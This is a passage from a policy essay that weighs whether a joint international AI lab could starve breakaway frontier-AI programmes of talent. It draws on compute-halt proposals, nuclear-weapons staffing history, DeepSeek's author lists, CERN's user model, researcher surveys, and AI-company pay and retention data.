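MIRI's alternative is to stop frontier development everywhere. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unregulated. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run on them would take roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Members would track new chips from the factory and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

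MIRI thinks limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms would steadily weaken them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about seven.

MIRI's proposal would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training methods that evade its limits. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The proposal begins with controls on chips but also restricts what researchers can do, which weakens the claim that people are the wrong thing to control.

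The rules would bar members from assisting banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Each member would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had once done the banned work, perhaps with an observer from the person's own government, and monitor where they worked. They could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

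Other provisions protect or reward researchers. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum, and confidentiality contracts could not stop them from speaking out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that the coalition would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would also make them more expensive for rogue states to hire. This is close to the brain drain argument, but it doesn't require a central lab, because the money could support people in hundreds of universities and companies, as long as none of them did the banned work.

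In the staffing condition, the teaching ban would lower R, while penalties and well-paid alternatives would lower s. The Technical Governance Team says that moving abroad should not protect researchers from arrest, and that governments should discourage people with sensitive knowledge from visiting rogue states. It is uncertain how well any of this would work outside the coalition. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large project with many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers might go unnoticed.

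### Red lines first, an inspectorate second

A narrower alternative starts with a short list of prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) launched with two partner organisations at the United Nations in September 2025, has the support of Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Some of its backers want governments to agree on the prohibitions first and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They left the inspectorate out of the call mainly to attract wider support.

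They argue against a joint lab because they think the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, so another lab would leave companies' incentives unchanged. They also see no need to settle every detail before acting, since the EU passed its AI Act before it had defined all the technical thresholds. Their plan has no special measures for researchers, so it would make a breakaway programme harder to staff only if people refused to work on something most governments had condemned.

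### What a joint lab could add to these controls

Supporters of a joint lab can accept most of these measures. Belfield proposes four institutions that would work together: national rules for frontier training, an international inspectorate, an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass inspection, and the allied project. He would not ban companies from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the project, which would pass them on once it had the next generation. Researchers who wanted to work at the frontier would then have a strong reason to join the project.

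A joint lab might also give countries a reason to accept the controls. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to its technology in return for stricter regulation. Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan, even non-members would get a share of the profits if they stayed below the compute limit and did not attack members. Such payments could reduce the number of governments that want a breakaway programme. MIRI does not rule out a joint project. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored one among the conditions that might allow the halt to end, so their disagreement with Belfield is partly about timing.

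Concentrating talent would add almost nothing to chip controls that worked perfectly. It is useful where those controls leave gaps, and the main gap is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed. If compute needs fell threefold a year, a run of 10²² FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today after a little over four years. It would take more than eight years if a shortage of researchers outside the lab halved the pace of that progress and the lab kept its own discoveries secret. MIRI's research ban is also meant to close this gap, but it depends on governments being able to enforce it. The lab, by contrast, could hire researchers from a country that has refused to sign, as long as that country lets them leave.

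Chip controls and research bans would also put many skilled people out of work. A joint lab could employ them, but so could MIRI's funded posts in safer research, with less risk from defectors. If the joint lab went on building frontier models, someone who left after ten years would take ten years of new methods to a breakaway programme. Someone who had spent those years in safer research would know little more about building frontier models than when the halt began.

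## How many people a breakaway programme needs, and how good they must be

The invented example assumed that a breakaway programme needs 150 people, the n in the staffing condition. If it needed 1,000, a joint lab could starve many programmes by hiring only part of the field, but if it needed ten, almost no amount of recruitment would be enough. Nuclear weapons offer the best historical evidence, because several small teams tried to repeat the work of much larger ones.

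### Three physicists and a library

The closest thing to an experiment on this question took place at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government. In spring 1964, the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb without using any secret information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recently finished their PhDs, and none had worked on weapons. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because analysts were asking which country would be next to get the bomb, and which after that.

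The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents on the project, reports that the laboratory let the physicists read only open literature, though they had some computer time and technical help that involved no secrets. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised.

The laboratory expected the work to take a year. It took nearly three, although the physicists spent only about three person-years on it in total. A veteran weapons designer, James Frank, then told them their bomb would have worked, with a force comparable to that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

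When officials heard about the result, one asked whether any three physicists could have done it. Frank suggested not. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But a quarter of a large country's new physicists is still a lot of people. The three also had advantages over the far more distinguished scientists who built the first bomb during the Second World War. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published physics.

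A design on paper leaves out most of the work of building a bomb. The physicists never had to obtain the nuclear material, make the parts or put them together. They assumed in their report that the plant to produce the material would cost about $60 million to build and employ several hundred people. South Africa used up to 400 people to build a few simple bombs. Frank also argued that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding would be much harder.

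The Livermore physicists were also under no political pressure to finish quickly. They could have finished a simpler design much sooner, but chose a harder one partly because it was more interesting. Two reviewers of the project pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

AI researchers have one advantage, since they can test a method on a small model before risking an expensive training run. Even so, the experiment is better evidence of how few people are needed to work out a method than of how few are needed to carry it out.

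### Small teams that built real machines

The history of the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for power stations or bombs, comes closer to a test of whether small teams can build things. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, argues that nearly every country could now make a basic centrifuge without foreign help. He bases this on the experience of 20 countries and on formerly secret British and American government studies.

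A chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski, gives the staffing figures. Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 developed ones that could enrich uranium for weapons without outside help. The British and American programmes of 1960 both began with engineers who had modest educations and almost no relevant knowledge. Neither programme had more than 15 technical staff, and they used tools like those in a college workshop. Each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's team started with three people, never had more than six, and was the slowest on record, taking almost six years. The average for programmes with known dates was 25 months.

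Production took more people but less skill. For their first pilot plant, the British hired milkmen to make parts on an assembly line. Kemp thinks a country could run a basic programme with about half a dozen trained engineers and a somewhat larger group of workers who could learn on the job.

These small teams were copying a machine that others had taken years to get right, and they had good instructions. Soviet scientists and captured Germans and Austrians had perfected the basic machine by 1953. One of the captives, Gernot Zippe, later reproduced it in the United States, and the US government published his reports, which almost all the new programmes that followed used.

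Kemp's figures also have a selection problem. All 20 countries got their centrifuges, so the 14 that managed without help are weak evidence of how likely a country that tries is to succeed. And a centrifuge is just one part of a weapons programme, so a team of 15 is a minimum for that part only.

Still, the figures weaken the brain drain argument. If engineers without experience could learn the job in 15 months, a rival employer could not have stopped them by hiring all the experienced ones. Kemp similarly thinks export controls on equipment can no longer prevent countries from building basic centrifuges, and that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. He would keep the controls, however. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* Kemp's view that they make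 the work harder and limit access to the best machines. Concentrating talent might similarly slow a programme and leave it with worse technology without stopping it.

Small teams are also hard to spot. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. According to Kemp's chapter, the United States spied intensely on the Soviet nuclear programme but learned of its centrifuge plants only after the Soviet Union collapsed, some 34 years later. Libya's much less successful programme went undetected for about 16 years. If a programme could train people whom nobody was watching, it would not help much to watch the known specialists, which supporters might claim as one benefit of a joint lab.

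In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that running a research and development programme remains hard. He thinks this difficulty held back Libya and possibly Iraq, but that it will be an obstacle for only a few countries in future.

### Programmes that had the people and failed

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks organisation matters much more than that. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, counts 17 countries that set up dedicated nuclear weapons projects:

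| Project began | Countries | Succeeded by 2012 | Average time to first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| After 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Six of the later projects failed, and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote. The slowdown is surprising because nuclear know-how spread widely over the same period. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, later projects should have gone faster.

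Hymans blames management. Building a bomb takes commitment, creative thinking and cooperation from many highly educated people, and he argues that managers get these by respecting their staff's professional judgement. Even Stalin's Soviet Union left its physicists a good deal of autonomy. China succeeded while it was desperately poor, and did best when the party kept Mao Zedong from interfering. The leaders of most later projects relied on fear and greed instead, which produced sloth, corruption and a habit of blaming others.

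Iraq is his most detailed example. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released the country's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge. The attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while the project went well. Then, in the mid-1980s, Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took it over. He made scientists compete by repeating each other's work and demanded changes of method that made earlier results almost useless. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to admit it, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush an expensive part cracked on its first test.

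By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq had spent ten years and $1 billion without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities, and Hymans thinks a motivated professional team could probably have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years. The case helps show the effect of management, which changed while the country and many of the conditions stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because the work may also have got harder over time.

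Libya did worse. It bought everything on offer from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Argentina chose the wrong expert. After the Second World War, Juan Perón recruited scientists from Nazi Germany and put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his new nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, a claim that was widely ridiculed. Hymans describes Richter as "part con man and part madman". However much money a government has, if it lacks good scientists it may also have no one who can tell whether a recruit is good.

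A 2013 Carnegie Endowment review of Hymans's book similarly concludes from Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina that a nuclear programme is more likely to fail if its leaders do not direct it towards specific, realistic goals.

Bad management may not fully explain the slowdown, because most of the later projects were in developing countries, which also faced export controls, inspections and occasional air raids. Hymans replies that the controls became formidable only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. But he admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and it is easy to find bad management in a project already known to have failed. North Korea managed its programme coercively and still became a nuclear-armed state, although Hymans notes that its first test, in 2006, largely fizzled. Coercive management therefore seems more likely to delay a programme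 than to stop it.

Yugoslavia provides more direct support for the brain drain argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe gave it generous help with civil nuclear technology. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that this help hastened the collapse of the country's nuclear programme, whereas critics would expect it to have brought Yugoslavia closer to a bomb. Foreign contacts gave Yugoslav scientists other career options, so they were more willing to object to what the government wanted or to leave. He concludes that their choices seriously undermined the programme.

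This is one case, and Hymans does not think foreign ties weaken every nuclear programme. But the case does suggest that a joint lab might hurt a breakaway programme without hiring all its staff. Scientists with a good alternative can refuse impossible deadlines, and a government that depends on fear to keep them working would have to treat them better or lose them. The lab would have less effect if the government closed the border, or if the scientists believed in the project. Iraq's experience after the 1981 bombing suggests that outside pressure can strengthen that belief.

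### The people behind DeepSeek's models

Evidence from AI itself is more recent and less complete. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, which beat earlier American models on some tests. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people named on the company's first five main papers.

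Zegart and Johnston found where 201 of the 223 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had studied or worked. More than half of the 201, 111 people, had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and all but four had spent some time at one. Only 49 had ever been at an American institution, most of them for just a year.

In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Johnston and Zegart added two more papers, including the one for DeepSeek's V4 model, which brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70% had ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to have stayed there.

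These numbers come from a public database of academic papers. According to Zegart and Johnston, the DeepSeek authors with current American affiliations included people at a children's hospital and a health company, but some of these are probably different people with the same name. Such mix-ups would tend to make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so the share who never left China may be higher than the study found.

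For the size of a team, author lists are a rough substitute for staff numbers. They can include people in business roles and leave out people who built the tools that everyone else used. The lists that Zegart and Johnston examined give these figures:

| Model or paper | People named | Breakdown, where given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's first language model | 86 authors | another 53 people helped with data, design, business or legal compliance |
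| DeepSeek's second paper | 156 | 105 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek V3 | 197 | 148 in research and engineering |
| DeepSeek R1 | 194 | 18 core contributors |
| OpenAI o1 | 265 authors | none |

V3 had 148 researchers and engineers, about as many as the 150 people in the invented example. The six models whose contributors the MIRI researchers counted averaged about 450 each. Companies differ in whom they credit, but a model near the frontier in early 2025 seems to have taken a few hundred people at most, and possibly fewer than 150 with technical skills.

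Within DeepSeek, a much smaller group of 31 people appeared on all five of the early papers. Another paper named only four core contributors, all of whom were also among the 18 named for R1. The Hoover Institution update, which covered seven papers, again found 31 people on every one, so the group seems to have stayed together as the company grew. Only ten of the 31 had careers entirely in China, a lower share than among all the authors. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered more in this group than the overall figures suggest, although the update's summary doesn't show what those people learned abroad.

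Zegart and Johnston dispute reports from the time, which often described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. They point out that the 31 regulars had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors listed for OpenAI's o1. However, DeepSeek's whole group had a lower median, 249, and OpenAI's average was far higher because of a few very famous researchers. Citations are also a poor measure of the skills that matter most here, because someone who has kept a huge training run from failing may have published almost nothing about it.

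It is hard to say how many of the 31 were irreplaceable, because these lists don't show who else could have done the work. Some may have had rare judgement about which experiments to run, while others may simply have joined early and stayed. If a joint lab had hired them away, the company would have had serious trouble in either case, but the trouble would have lasted much longer if nobody else there could learn to replace them.

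### Do followers need fewer people?

A breakaway programme would usually be following the joint lab, and the nuclear evidence suggests that followers need fewer people to find a workable method. The Livermore physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and the centrifuge engineers could read Zippe's reports. DeepSeek also had fewer named contributors than many American models. R1 followed OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, so its developers could at least see that the general approach worked. But 194 contributors is not dramatically fewer than 265, so copying the basic idea did not reduce the job to a few people.

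Hymans's figures suggest that followers don't always have an easier time than pioneers. Countries that started after 1970 knew more at the outset than the pioneers had, but those that succeeded at all took more than twice as long. A follower has less to discover but still has to build things, find mistakes and keep good people working together.

How much a follower saves would also depend on whether the joint lab published its methods. If it did, the follower could use them much as the centrifuge teams used Zippe's reports. If the lab kept them secret, as Brundage suggests, outsiders would know that something was possible but would have to work out how. The Livermore physicists managed that, but they could draw on twenty years of open research on related subjects. A programme trying to repeat a discovery made last month inside a closed lab would have much less published work to use.

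A programme's staffing needs also depend on its goal. A programme that wants one particular dangerous ability, rather than the best model in the world, might need only a small team of competent but not brilliant people. That would make n smaller for some of the most worrying programmes.

### Headcount, leaders or organisation

A state or large company could find a few hundred capable engineers, even if many of them had never trained a frontier model. The evidence suggests that it would be harder to find experienced leaders who can teach the others, and managers who will let them do their jobs. Jafar's return helped to get Iraq's project going, but many skilled people could achieve little once Kamel was in charge.

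How much a joint lab could do depends heavily on how rare good leaders are. Suppose, using the estimate from MIRI researchers, that about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies could all do the work. Suppose also that 5% of them, or 250 people, would join a breakaway programme, and that the lab recruits willing and unwilling staff at the same rate. If the programme needs 150 of the 250, the lab can leave it short by hiring more than 40% of the 5,000. If the programme needs only 18 experienced people, the number of core contributors to R1, and can train everyone else, the lab has to hire more than 93%.

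Suppose that only 500 of the 5,000 could fill those 18 posts. At the same 5%, the programme has 25 candidates, and the lab would have to hire only a little over 28% of the 500 to leave it short. So the lab can find it easier to leave a programme short of staff when it needs a few exceptional people than when it needs many ordinary ones. But these calculations, like the original example, leave out newcomers and defectors.

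The second version is probably closer to the truth for a programme that starts from nothing. A centrifuge is a fairly simple machine that engineers could perfect in a workshop, whereas V3 took nearly 150 researchers and engineers at a company that had already built other models. This judgement relies heavily on evidence from one company, and could change if AI systems take over more of the work.

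The question is largely settled for China, because DeepSeek has already assembled a team that can build near-frontier models. More than half of its authors with known careers have never left Chinese institutions. A joint lab without China would have little chance of starving such a programme of talent. It would have to persuade people to leave an employer that already gives them colleagues, chips and interesting work, and China could train replacements for many of those who left.

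At the other extreme, a badly run dictatorship might have a great deal of money and still fail, as Iraq and Libya did, so a joint lab would be preventing a success that was already unlikely. The lab could make the most difference to a programme in between, such as one in a small, wealthy state with competent managers and plenty of young engineers but nobody who had led a large training run. Hiring most of the world's engineers would do little to stop such a programme if it could train its own. To keep it short of leaders, the lab would have to attract and retain the few people who could train new ones.

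## Whether the best researchers would join a joint lab and stay

To keep experienced leaders away from breakaway programmes, a joint lab would have to persuade them to join and stay. The share who do both is p in the staffing condition. Nobody can observe p for a lab that doesn't exist, but CERN's staffing, surveys of AI researchers and job moves by staff at today's AI companies give some idea of how high it could be.

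### CERN's visitors

Twelve European governments founded CERN partly to stop a brain drain. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that after the Second World War Europe's best scientists were leaving for the United States, where they found the money and the most interesting work.

Seifert, in an informal history of CERN's founding, gives much of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist whose colleagues had left. In 1946 Enrico Fermi offered Amaldi a professorship in Chicago. Amaldi turned it down because he was shocked at how secretive Fermi had become about his work, and he spent the following years campaigning for a shared European accelerator. Seifert also suspects that the US government backed CERN because a large laboratory without reactors would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. He guesses that this may have delayed the French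 bomb, which was tested in 1960, by two to ten years. If he is right, CERN was an early test of something like the brain drain argument, but he describes his account as a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research.

Most of the scientists who do experiments at CERN are "users", who keep their posts at other institutions, so CERN did not end the brain drain by hiring Europe's physicists. CERN (2025) counted 12,406 users at the end of 2024 and lists them by the location of their home institute. The largest group, 2,101 people, came from institutes in the United States, which isn't a member. Italy, the largest member by this measure, had 1,657, and China had 472.

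Scientists come to CERN for a while, then take what they have learned back to their universities, research groups and companies, which Hoos and Irgens count as one of its strengths. A lab meant to leave other programmes short of know-how would steadily leak it under the same arrangement. The visitors would hardly count towards p, since any of them could return to full-time work at home.

There is a political reason to copy CERN's arrangement. Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) describes a plan by the same confederation, then called CLAIRE, for a central AI institute that would host up to 800 researchers but employ no permanent academics. If it did, governments might fear that it would undercut their own national plans for AI. Leading scholars would instead receive large grants to spend part of their time there. If each visitor stayed three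 months, 3,200 people a year could pass through the 800 places, all still employed elsewhere.

An American rival might have weakened CERN's hold on particle physics, which comes from its accelerator, but Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. CERN's 2,101 users from American institutes suggest that scientists will cross an ocean for a machine they can't use at home, although we can't know how many would have chosen the American collider if it had been built.

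Even if limits on other chip clusters gave a joint AI lab a similar attraction, researchers might not move there. They can run experiments on distant chips over a network, so they could use the lab's machines without leaving their current employers. CERN's example suggests that a lab can control the best equipment in a field while employing few of the people who use it.

### What researchers said in 2019 and 2020

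AI researchers liked the idea of an international lab when someone last asked them in detail, but that was seven years ago. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it, all of whom had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), so each organisation's average score is based on roughly 100 answers.

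| Organisation | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organisation similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

Researchers with first degrees from the United States and from China gave the CERN-like organisation almost the same score, 2.13 and 2.09. They disagreed sharply about the Chinese government, which the US group scored at 0.14 and the Chinese group at 1.30. The groups were very small (only 12 people in the Chinese group rated the CERN-like organisation), but the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to recruit from both countries.

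Researchers can trust an institution without wanting to work there. The survey's respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities (80% against 68%) and had less influential publication records, so the survey may be least informative about the top researchers, whom a joint lab would most need.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers should publish. Of those who answered, 84% thought that a general description of the methods must always be shared, but only 22% thought the trained model must be. Brundage suggests that a joint lab hide its methods, which would have offended most of these researchers in 2019, whereas keeping only the weights secret would have offended few. But the preference for sharing methods has turned out to be weaker than it sounds, because many researchers have since moved to companies, where Miserocchi and colleagues found that they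 publish less.

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports which countries the same respondents thought they had a better than 25% chance of moving to within three years. Of those not already living in the country concerned, 58% named the United States, 35% Britain, 28% Canada, 25% Switzerland and 16% France. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on such decisions, chosen by 91%. A lab in Geneva would start at a disadvantage to one in California, but it would bring Switzerland the kind of opportunity that people move for. The treaty could also help by giving staff an easy right to live in Switzerland, since 69% of respondents living in the United States thought visa and immigration problems were seriously hindering AI research there.

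Some researchers are also drawn home. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 53% saw at least that chance of moving to China, which was much less popular with everyone else. A joint lab would have to compete with these ties as well as with other employers.

The evidence on government work is mixed. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine”?* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 about projects funded by the Department of Defense. About 38% felt positive about working on one, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. The most persuasive reasons to take part were interesting research and the chance to do good, and respondents preferred basic research and humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. Only 4% of those emailed replied, so the percentages are rough. However,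 CSET, their centre at Georgetown University, notes that a second survey also found most technology professionals willing to do defence work.

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. A joint lab that kept to civilian research could appeal to people who would refuse a military project. If the lab's members began to use its models for weapons, some of these skilled researchers might leave angry and look for work elsewhere.

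All of these answers date from before ChatGPT. The researchers were choosing between universities, companies and governments when companies paid well, but far less than they later would.

### Matching the companies' pay

Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that American technology companies now offer "sport star salaries" of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. In the summer of 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, often approached top researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple himself, according to OODA Loop. Shares can be worth even more, and Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that they can make early employees billionaires.

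Most people in the field earn far less than the top researchers. Kiorri's *The AI brain drain* gives typical base salaries of $140,000 to $210,000 for experienced AI engineers in the United States, and $90,000 to $150,000 for senior ones in western and northern Europe. A well-funded public lab could match those salaries, but matching top pay for a large staff would be much harder. Paying 1,000 researchers $10 million each would cost $10 billion a year, most of the annual budget that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for its European lab. Paying 30 exceptional leaders $50 million each would cost $1.5 billion, which is at least conceivable.

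Pay rules might still prevent a joint lab from matching the largest private offers. An international organisation such as CERN has to offer terms that can attract professionals from every member state, including the one with the highest salaries, but it also has to give equal pay for work of equal value. A joint lab with the same rules could compete with ordinary American salaries, but it would have trouble justifying a $50 million offer to one researcher when a colleague did similar work for $300,000.

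Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab can sometimes keep its staff without such offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's. He said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. But they owned shares in a company that was growing very fast. Nolan's interviews with current and former DeepMind staff suggest that people left Google partly for the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A lab owned by governments would probably have no shares to give, so it would need to rely more on its purpose, its computers and the quality of its staff to attract researchers.

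According to Kiorri, Europe loses researchers partly over money, but also because those who want to work on the biggest models go where the biggest clusters are. The Centre for Future Generations wants 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips for its lab for a similar reason, though it expects that whoever sets them up would have to come from industry.

### How long people stay

Retention varies a good deal among the leading AI companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, calculated how many of the people these companies hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information to compare the number of researchers and advanced engineers joining each lab with the number leaving.

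| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The ratio of arrivals to departures is a poor guide to loyalty because it depends heavily on growth. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by 152% a year, so it would have many more arrivals than departures even if its staff were unhappy. Once a joint lab reached its intended size, it would have about one arrival for every departure, however content its staff were.

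SignalFire's retention figures are more useful here. In the invented example, the lab starves a breakaway programme if it employs more than 70% of the world's qualified people. Suppose it starts with 90% and loses them as slowly as Anthropic lost its recruits. It would have 72% of the original worldwide pool after two years and fall below the threshold a few months later. At OpenAI's rate, it would have 60% after two years.

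That is too pessimistic for a lab with a legal monopoly, because many people who leave an AI company today go to a direct rival. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. Those moves would have been impossible if governments had merged or closed those companies' frontier projects. Suppose that 60% of Anthropic's leavers would also have stayed. The joint lab would then lose 8% of its people every two years instead of 20%, and would take about six years to fall from 90% to 70%. It could also rehire some of those who left. But people who wanted to leave and had nowhere good to go might be tempted by a breakaway programme, so the law would keep p high but make some staff less loyal.

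DeepMind's recent history shows that a dominant lab can lose its lead in hiring. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, although it still had Google's money, computers and reputation. Current and former employees told Nolan that rivals had offered large sums, but also that morale was sinking and that people were frustrated with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that staff who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products. DeepMind had also made publishing harder, with a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki's researchers think this may have put off people who cared about research.

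A joint lab would not have to sell chatbots, which might appeal to some of the people who left DeepMind. But it would probably publish less than DeepMind does if it followed the security advice of Brundage or Hausenloy and colleagues. Governments would also control it, and they could change its purpose as abruptly as Google changed DeepMind's.

DeepMind's decline is easy to exaggerate, because it is still hiring more researchers and engineers than it loses. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers over a year but only 15.6% of joiners, which Zeki reports as a net loss of expertise. But if about two people joined for every one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. It did lose many experienced teams. Of the 29 named authors that Zeki counted on the paper for AlphaFold2, the protein-structure system that led to a Nobel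 prize, 13 have left.

Zeki's data also indicate how big a joint lab would have to be. The firm tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, about four times MIRI's more narrowly defined estimate of 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. To employ 70% of Zeki's group, a joint lab would need more than 14,600 researchers and engineers, more than CERN has users. The companies also keep hiring outsiders. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry, found that Anthropic's main sources of recruits include the payments company Stripe and the data company Databricks, along with Google and Meta. If a frontier lab can use engineers from a payments company, a breakaway programme may be able to as well.

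### Leaving to start a company

Many of the most famous researchers have left their employers to start their own companies. The Economist counted 29 research-focused AI companies, or "neolabs", founded over two years, which raised a combined $23 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and has raised about $8 billion for it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab.

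Google has also lost leading researchers. David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to build superintelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver then hired several more DeepMind veterans. Nolan reports that one of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, had been chief technology officer of another start-up less than two weeks earlier.

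In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026). Thousands of people applied for jobs there in the first 24 hours. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was one of the investors.

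Researchers don't need to be very famous to attract investors. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, describes an OpenAI researcher who was in talks to raise $200 million for a company that had no name or product.

These founders already had excellent colleagues, plenty of compute and high pay. They left because they also wanted something else, such as control over their research or a large share of the profits. A public lab could give its senior scientists some freedom to choose their own projects, but it couldn't put all of them in charge. A lab that loses a leader can also lose part of a team. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, says that people who leave DeepMind to set up on their own often bring friends with them.

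The neolabs would lose some of their funding if governments banned frontier work outside the joint lab, since few investors would finance an illegal company. A rich state outside the agreement could still make similar offers. It would have trouble persuading people to move, but $1.2 billion is not much for a government, and a team of 43 is small enough to recruit one person at a time.

A few researchers might prefer a joint lab to anything a company could offer. Safe Superintelligence says it exists to build superintelligence safely and sell nothing else. Singh also reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic warning about the risks of AI, called for more coordination between companies and governments. People with those worries would be natural recruits for a joint lab, but few of them would have joined a reckless programme anyway.

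### Clearances, nationality and shares

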